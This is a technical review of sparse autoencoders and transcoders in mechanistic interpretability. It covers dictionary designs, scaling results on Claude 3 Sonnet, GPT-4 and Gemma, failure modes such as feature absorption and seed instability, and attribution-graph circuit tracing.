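In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK, which keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In the example, *k* = 1 keeps C at 5 and the reconstruction is perfect. TopK needs no penalty, so nothing pushes the activations down. Researchers can also choose the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. To measure shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active in trained autoencoders and looked for better activation values. The better values tended to be higher for ReLU autoencoders, but not for TopK ones. The drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly *k* latents, however simple or complicated it is.

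JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary. Each latent has its own learned threshold. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged and those below it become zero, so a threshold of 4.5 would also solve the example. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a toy case with noise. When a feature is absent, the encoder's readings are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, they have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold at 1 blocks 84% of the noise and loses only 2% of the real signals. It also leaves a reading of 2 unchanged, whereas a ReLU with the same cut-off would reduce it to 1.

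In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues trained JumpReLU autoencoders with a penalty on the number of active latents (L0) instead of the sum of their activations. This makes training harder because a small change in a threshold usually leaves the count the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and they had to use an approximation. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU gave more accurate reconstructions than TopK for the same number of active latents. However, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that human raters found the latents from both designs about equally interpretable, so better designs have apparently improved accuracy more than interpretability.

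### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

| Year | Model | Where the autoencoders were | Latents in the largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One-layer Transformer | Its only MLP | 131,072 |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 34 million |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million |
| 2024 | Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters | Every layer of the two smaller models, three layers of the largest | 1 million |
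| 2025 | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | Every layer | 1 million |

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic started with a model that has only 512 neurons, and mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are Arabic, but Arabic makes up 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the latent makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder is trained without any information about what the model does with its activations. Looking at individual neurons would not have revealed the feature, since even the neuron that best matches the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

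One author also rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and he considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

At the time it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token. Many latents were much more abstract than those in the one-layer model:

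- A Golden Gate Bridge latent is active on text about the bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text.
- Another latent responds to errors in computer code. It is active on a misspelled variable in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.
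- A third responds to functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function that does the adding.

Templeton and colleagues then steered the model by fixing latents at chosen values. Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge latent was set to ten times its highest normal activation. Raising the code-error latent made the model invent an error message for correct code. Setting that latent to a large negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. When the addition latent was turned up, the model answered that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3.

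These effects are specific and match the labels, which researchers had chosen by looking only at when the latents were active. But the usual limit of steering applies, especially because these values are far outside the normal range.

### Dead latents and lost performance

Larger dictionaries can leave many latents unused. In the dictionary with 34 million latents, about 65% were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. This compares with 35% in the dictionary with 4 million latents and 2% in the smallest. A latent has no effect on the reconstruction when it is inactive, so training provides no signal for improving it, and a latent that is inactive on every input stays that way.

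Bricken and colleagues had periodically reset dead latents to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead initialized the encoder weights as a copy of the decoder's directions and added a second training goal, which trained dead latents to predict the part of the input that the active ones failed to reconstruct. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4, compared with up to 90% in their experiments without any remedy.

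A second drawback is that the latents don't fully reproduce the activations. Templeton and colleagues report that they explain at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% could be unexplained. To find out whether the missing part matters, researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model, which is the usual faithfulness check.

How good a reconstruction looks depends on the comparison. Bricken and colleagues compared the rise in loss from using the reconstructed activations with the rise from setting all the MLP's activations to zero. By that measure, an autoencoder with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of what the MLP contributes, and one with 131,072 recovered 94.5%. The GPT-4 autoencoder recovers 98.2% by a similar measure, but zeroing GPT-4's residual stream damages its predictions so much that even a bad reconstruction gets a high score. Gao and colleagues therefore also compared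 GPT-4 with models trained using less compute. With the reconstructed activations, GPT-4 predicts text as well as a model trained with about 10% of its pretraining compute.

Replacing the activations at a single layer with their reconstruction therefore had the same effect on loss as cutting GPT-4's training compute by 90%. Language models improve slowly with compute, so even a cut this large corresponds to a modest rise in loss, and the altered model was still a good one. But the reconstruction was missing much of what GPT-4 had learned from the last 90% of its compute, which is presumably what people would most like to explain.

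### How the error falls with size

Gao and colleagues trained many autoencoders on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the unexplained share of the variance. It depends on the number of latents *F* and the number active per token, *k*. With *k* = 32, the formula simplifies to

unexplained share ≈ 1.49 × *F*⁻⁰·¹⁶³ + 0.20

The first term falls by about 11% each time the number of latents doubles, but the second doesn't fall. The table gives the formula's values for two settings of *k*. Its last two rows are for sizes well beyond those that Gao and colleagues tested.

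| Latents | Unexplained with 32 active | Unexplained with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

The constant term surprised Gao and colleagues. It may arise because activations contain noise, or structure that isn't made of sparse directions, and a dictionary captures these only extremely slowly as it grows. The term can't be a strict limit on error, because an autoencoder with infinitely many latents could place one at every possible activation vector and reconstruct everything with *k* = 1. That dictionary would explain nothing, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

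Larger dictionaries also need more training data. For autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as *F*⁰·⁶⁵, where *F* is the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so ten times as many latents take about 45 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues expect the data requirement to grow faster eventually, since each latent would otherwise learn from fewer examples. They also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error.

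### Why rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that whether a concept gets its own latent depends mostly on how often its name appears in the training data. A concept had an even chance of getting a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so the threshold was roughly one appearance in 12 million tokens. Finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably take about a billion live latents.

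Training favors latents for common concepts because the loss is an average over tokens. A latent lowers the loss by the error it removes when its concept appears, multiplied by how often the concept appears. Suppose two latents each remove 10 units of error when their concepts appear. If one concept appears once in 1,000 tokens, its latent lowers the average loss by 0.01. If the other appears once in a billion, its latent lowers the loss by 0.00000001, and training will use that latent for a more common concept instead.

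The frequencies of words and many other things tend to follow Zipf's law, under which the millionth most common item is a tenth as common as the hundred-thousandth. Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is why the threshold is inversely proportional to the size of the dictionary.

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone searching the dictionary could easily miss a rare and dangerous topic represented this way.

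Some of the new latents in a larger dictionary divide up existing concepts. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest Sonnet dictionary corresponds to two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They had seen a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three and then many more as the dictionary grew. The larger Sonnet dictionaries also contained some entirely new latents, such as a group for earthquakes.

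Templeton and colleagues thought Sonnet's middle layer probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. Finding all the features in every layer with 2024 methods would have taken much more compute than training Sonnet did.

### Every layer of Gemma

The Sonnet and GPT-4 autoencoders covered one layer each, and outsiders couldn't examine either model's weights. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders on the open Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents in total but no more than about a million in any one autoencoder. For the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, they covered the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer. The project took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 petabytes of activations.

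Replacing the residual stream did more damage than replacing the output of one MLP or a set of attention heads, which makes sense because a single layer adds only a small part of the stream. The autoencoders did worst on a multilingual dataset, probably because their training text was mostly English.

*Gemma Scope 2*, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters, according to company figures quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe several changes to training. One is a penalty on latents that are active too often, which eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens. Another is Matryoshka training, in which the first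 part of the dictionary has to give a reasonable reconstruction by itself. This encourages general latents to come first. It might also reduce splitting, but McDougall and colleagues list that as an open question.

The largest Gemma 3 model still has only about 1% as many weights as Kimi K3. Errors may also be harder to control in deeper layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed limits on the mismatch between a model and its autoencoders, and these limits widen with depth in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B. They are wide partly because the calculation must use conservative estimates to account for JumpReLU's sudden jump.

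Google DeepMind seems unlikely to lead another big increase in scale soon. Its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has deprioritized fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders, and McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about new autoencoder designs than about using existing ones.

### Labelling millions of latents

The largest Sonnet dictionary has far too many live latents for people to label, so language models write the labels. Bricken and colleagues used a method from earlier OpenAI work:

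1. Show Claude pieces of text with the latent's activation on each token, and ask for an explanation.
2. Give Claude only the explanation and some new text, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
3. Score the explanation by the correlation between predicted and true activations.

Claude's scores were significantly higher for latents than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the explanation to predict whether a latent or neuron makes a particular next token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons. Random guessing would give 50%.

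This kind of scoring is expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that predicting the activations of 100,000 latents on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. In a cheaper test, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well a label fits the text where the latent is active. In another cheaper test, McDougall and colleagues gave a model the label and a shuffled list of passages and asked it which ones activate the latent.

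A label can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well because it covers every case in which the latent is active, but it wrongly predicts activity on every other "stop". This error becomes more serious as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Missed activations are harder to measure. Templeton and colleagues could check that the bridge latent's strongest activations were nearly all on text about the bridge, but they had no rigorous way to find all the text that should have activated a latent and didn't.

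Gao and colleagues also tried using the labels in place of the latents. They wrote each label as a set of short word patterns, predicted the latents' activations from those patterns, and fed the resulting reconstruction into GPT-2 small. The model performed better than it would have with an explanation based only on pairs of adjacent tokens. That is a weak baseline, but the test is good because it penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow, as well as anything the dictionary leaves out. For GPT-4, they acknowledged that many latents did not yet have a single clear meaning when judged on randomly chosen activations.

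Even an accurate description of when a latent is active may reveal little about what it does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner studied this in the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes. They used latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that covers several layers. Two latents appeared to mean "green", and both were active when a model was asked the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent was involved in writing green as a numerical colour code.

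They collected ten groups of these lookalike latents and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the one in each group that affected the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that most strongly activates each latent, which is the usual basis for labels. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the tokens each latent promotes and the later latents it connects to. These cases were deliberately hard, but the first score is barely better than chance.

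### Too many latents on one page

A trained autoencoder can also produce more activations than people can easily read. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 1,000-token answer produces 100,000 activations, many of them about punctuation or grammar. In the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson average the residual stream over all the tokens in one conversation turn and train the autoencoder on these averages. The same answer then has about 100 active latents in total.

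In one conversation used to compare ordinary and turn-averaged autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B, the user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The most active ordinary latents were about digits and arithmetic. The most active turn-averaged latent was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is what someone checking the conversation would want to know.

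A Claude judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the latents to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, which often correspond to particular words. So averaging works better for an overview of a long transcript, but an investigator who needs to know which sentence caused a problem would still need to check the individual tokens.

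## Are sparse autoencoder features the model's own units?

Nothing in a sparse autoencoder's training requires its latents to match the units the model computes with, so they might be just a convenient description. For many purposes that would be fine. But some researchers hope to get a full list of a model's features and use it to check, for example, that the model never lies. That only works if the latents are the model's own units, in which case four things should be true:

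1. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start should find the same latents.
2. Latents should not keep breaking into smaller ones as the dictionary grows.
3. The latents should vanish when the model has learned nothing.
4. They should leave little unexplained.

If one of these fails, the model may have no such units, or the autoencoder may just be bad at finding them.

### Retraining with a different seed

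Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one MLP of Pythia 160M. Both received the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

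A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner latent. This threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows angles of up to about 45 degrees, but only 42% of latents met it. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% met it.

With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no match in any of the other dictionaries. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in another run was only 0.10.

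The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more repeatable than TopK autoencoders, a newer design that reconstructs activations better. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents in common.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across many models and autoencoder designs, they found that the latents that reappear account for most of the autoencoders' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text, and each has little effect.

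They also suggest why good latents can fail to match. Suppose the model stores something in a plane. Any two perpendicular directions in that plane can describe every point in it, so two runs may learn pairs that differ by a rotation. Comparing latents one at a time would then show no match, even though both runs had found the same plane. Some of the disagreement is therefore not noise, but in such cases the single latent is the wrong unit. A latent with little average effect could also matter a lot on the rare inputs where it is active.

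### Einstein in six pieces

Larger dictionaries tend to split latents. For example, one latent for San Francisco became eleven. If the splitting eventually stopped, researchers could train a large enough dictionary and treat its latents as the basic parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents.

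They first inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". So small dictionaries are incomplete, as one would expect.

A different problem with large dictionaries is that one latent can combine features the model stores separately. Suppose a model stores three colours and three shapes separately. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one has to be active. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combinations even if the model itself uses the six parts.

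Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the latent directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2.

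This is good evidence that larger dictionaries don't converge on indivisible parts, but weaker evidence about the units GPT-2 itself uses. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its list of parts leaves out much of a typical latent. A model could also represent Einstein as a single unit whose direction is close to those for Germany and physics, because all three appear in similar texts.

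### Why a latent for "starts with S" misses "short"

Sparsity can also leave a latent inactive on inputs where we would expect it to be active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word. In one dictionary, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S", and it is active on most words that do. But it is inactive on "short", and latent 1085, which responds to that word, is active instead. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

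A small calculation shows why training produces it. Suppose the model stores "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions *s* and *t*, each of length 1. The activation for the word "short" is then *s* + *t*, which a dictionary can rebuild in two ways:

| | Active latents | Reconstruction | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | *s* + *t* | 2 |
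| With absorption | "short" at 1.41 | *s* + *t* | 1.41 |

In the second row, the direction of the "short" latent points halfway between *s* and *t*, so it includes information about the first letter. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty. Including the letter in the "short" latent never causes an error, because "short" always starts with S. The "starts with S" latent still has to be active on other words, but it is not active on "short".

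Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma. Latent 1085's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's was, but latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly, so the two latents added about the same amount of that direction. Removing latent 1085 affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. After the researchers took the "starts with S" part out of latent 1085's direction, removing the latent had no significant effect.

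They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only counts cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. They can easily miss the problem this way, because the text that most strongly activates latent 6510 does consist of words starting with S. A "deception" latent used as an alarm might not activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own latent.

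### Autoencoders for untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Then they trained autoencoders on the activations and had Llama 3.1 70B label a sample of the latents.

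In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Their scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared.

The control suggests why latents from random networks can be easy to label. A word such as "tasks" normally starts out as the same vector wherever it appears, and random layers don't destroy this information, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for that word. In the random networks, latents in every layer mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents were still easy to label.

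So autoencoders find the simple latents even in a model that has learned nothing, but not the more abstract ones. A random network could hardly have a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. But a high average label score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomised the autoencoder instead. In the mildest version, each latent's decoder direction had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. One such autoencoder explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal one. In another design, the latents' labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful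 features.

That seems right, but this baseline is less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values, which lets them turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to it. When the directions were completely fixed, variance explained fell to 58%. The encoder largely determines when latents are active, and when it was random, only about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7.

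Training therefore makes a difference on these measures. It made less difference on another common test, which finds the single latent that best detects a concept, such as whether a review is positive. Guessing scores 0.50 on this test, and the randomised autoencoders never scored more than 0.07 below the normal ones. At one sparsity setting, completely random directions and learned ones both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

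Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions to test whether autoencoders recover them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none. So even if a language model consists of sparse directions, current autoencoders may miss most of them, and their failures on real models are weaker evidence that those models lack such directions.

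### An error that doesn't shrink

Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 implied that some error would remain however large the dictionary became. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what autoencoders leave out in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They could typically predict about half of the error by multiplying the original activation by one fixed matrix, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% between dictionaries. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

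As the dictionary grows, the predictable part of the error shrinks, presumably because it includes features that smaller dictionaries haven't learned yet. But in the middle layers, if the number of active latents is fixed, the unpredictable part stays about the same size even when the dictionary grows by orders of magnitude.

If the constant part of the error consisted of undiscovered features, a new autoencoder should be able to find them. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the constant part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were somewhat harder to label. Choosing the latents' activations with a more powerful method than the usual encoder hardly reduced the constant part.

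A gap of five percentage points is small, so this is only moderate evidence that the constant part differs in kind. But both parts worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so a dictionary that omits the constant part leaves out something the model uses.

### Days of the week and the length of a line

A dictionary of directions may also fit badly because some features need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and different dog breeds never occur together. A position on a circle needs two dimensions because it can't be split in either way. Its coordinates aren't independent, since the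 horizontal one narrows the vertical one down to two values, and they are usually active together, since both are usually nonzero.

They searched for such features by grouping latents with similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the groups for days of the week and months of the year formed circles in calendar order. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles to add days or months, much as the small network in Nanda and colleagues' study adds numbers on a circle.

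An autoencoder could describe a circle with two axes, but most points would then need two active latents. Sparsity favours placing many latents around the circle and using one at a time. If the circle has a radius of 1 and 7 evenly spaced latents, a point midway between two of them has a squared error of 0.19. With 14 latents this falls to 0.05, and with 28 to 0.01. Adding latents always reduces this error, so there is no correct number of them. Training runs with different seeds may also place the latents at different points on the circle.

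In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a curved feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. When text has a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line will break, although its input is tokens and not an image of the page. It adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the number of characters as a position on a curve. Attention heads then transform such curves to determine where the line should break.

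Gurnee and colleagues describe the latents as dividing this curve into pieces, like place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Each latent may be easy to label, for example as "about 40 characters so far". But a list of these labels doesn't show that the latents represent neighbouring positions on one curve, and the model's calculation depends on the curve's shape.

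However, some of these pieces may be real. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B is continuous by moving an activation around it in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as it would if there were seven separate states.

Points between the days also didn't seem to represent anything. Engels and colleagues had reported that times of day shift the representation towards neighbouring days, but Gupta and colleagues found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" produced similar shifts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted, whereas moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

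If this is right, seven latents might describe the days quite well, provided the description also includes their order. The result doesn't necessarily extend to line length, because a line can have many more lengths than a week has days. Gupta and colleagues call for similar tests on other curves.

### Can better training fix this?

One response is Matryoshka training, which Gemma Scope 2 uses. In the version that *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, there is a series of sizes *m*, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and for each one the first *m* latents have to reconstruct the input without the rest:

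*x*′ₘ = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *fₘdₘ*

This discourages absorption. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent appears only in a larger one. If the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If that latent is active, the error is 1. Absorption still reduces the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ, but that outweighs the extra error of 1 only if λ is above about 1.7.

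*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says these autoencoders tend to be the best or nearly the best at detecting and removing specific concepts, but that the design doesn't guarantee that different runs find the same features. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data with rare features, Matryoshka was one of the three designs that recovered under a tenth of them. So the design probably helps with absorption, but not much with finding the model's own units.

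### Latents that work without being unique

Defenders can also point out that latents have causal effects. For example, removing the Arabic latent made a model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is stronger evidence than the Golden Gate Bridge steering, which used extreme activations. Steering also often breaks the model, as Grindrod (2026) notes in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*.

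Korznikov and colleagues compared the causal effects of learned and random latents by using them to edit facts, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. They combined how often an edit worked with how well it left other facts unchanged into a single score. Normal autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 across most settings, and those with completely random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Learned directions are clearly better for this, but random ones work well enough that a successful edit doesn't show that a latent is one of the model's own units.

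Another reply is to give up the claim that latents are the model's own units, so that two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever works best for the task.

As with circuits, a description that isn't unique may be enough to fix a particular error, but not to prove that a model lacks some dangerous feature. If a search for a latent about lying finds nothing, a dictionary with a different seed or size might still contain one, or the information might be in the part of the activations that none of the dictionaries reconstruct.

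## Can features be traced into circuits in a production language model?

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers need to know how its latents affect each other, which even a perfect dictionary of latents would not show. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that trace these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it had released the previous October. The resulting circuits are much more detailed than circuits of whole attention heads, but researchers find them by studying a partial copy of the model instead of the model itself.

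### Why MLP layers get in the way

Suppose latents A and B each add 1 to the input of a neuron, and the neuron outputs only the part of its input above 1.5. The neuron outputs 0 when only A is active and 0.5 when both are, so A's contribution depends on whether B is active. An MLP layer has thousands of neurons like this, and each latent affects many of them. A's influence on a latent in a later layer therefore has no fixed value, and working it out for even one input to the model means tracing it through thousands of neurons that have no clear meaning.

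A transcoder avoids the neurons by learning to predict the MLP's output directly from its input. It is built like a sparse autoencoder, which instead learns to rebuild its own input. In the example, a transcoder might learn one latent that is active when A and B occur together. The direct effect of a latent *s* on the input of a latent *t* in a later layer is *fₛ* × (*dₛ*·*eₜ*), where *fₛ* is the activation of *s*, *dₛ* its output direction and *eₜ* the encoder weights of *t*. The part in brackets depends only on the weights. If it is 0.4 and *fₛ* is 3, *s* adds 1.2 to the input of *t*, whatever else is active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used this to trace circuits through the MLPs of GPT-2 small, including the one that predicts the year in which a war ended.

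### Latents that write to every later layer

Models often strengthen the same information layer after layer, which clutters a circuit. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven steps, all of them latents for Copenhagen. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened such paths with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer, but has a separate output direction for the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The prediction for the third MLP, for example, is

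*y*′₃ = *D*₁₃*f*₁ + *D*₂₃*f*₂ + *D*₃₃*f*₃

where *f*₁ is the list of all latent activations at layer 1, and *D*₁₃ holds the directions in which those latents write to layer 3. The seven Copenhagen steps collapsed into latents in the first layer. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders.

### From a prompt to an attribution graph

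Once the transcoder is trained, the method works on one prompt at a time:

1. Swap every MLP for the transcoder's prediction. The result is the replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. At each layer and token, add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the prediction. These corrections are the error nodes.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, so that each head uses the weights it had in the original run whatever else changes. Do the same for the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream.
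4. Calculate how much each active latent adds to the input of every later latent and to the output.
5. Prune the parts with little influence on the output.
6. Group latents with similar roles by hand.
7. Test the resulting account by intervening on the original model.

After the third step, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes correct any difference between the two, however large.

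Freezing makes the fourth step simple, because the only remaining nonlinearity is each latent's own threshold. A latent's input is the sum of the edges leading into it. In an invented example, a latent that promotes "Austin" receives 1.5 from latents about Texas, 1.0 from latents about capitals, 0.3 from an error node and −0.4 from everything else. The latent is active if the total, 2.4, exceeds its threshold. Tracing stops at an error node, because nothing leads into it.

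Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and scale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If Dallas latents supply half of the input to the Texas latents, and these supply 40% of the input to the output, the path between them carries 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. With the scaled edges in a matrix *A*, the influence along paths of every length is

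*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

This is why the researchers also group latents by hand. On a prompt that asks for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents respond to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the three can count as one. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed, so the final diagram depends partly on their judgement.

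### Dallas, Texas, Austin

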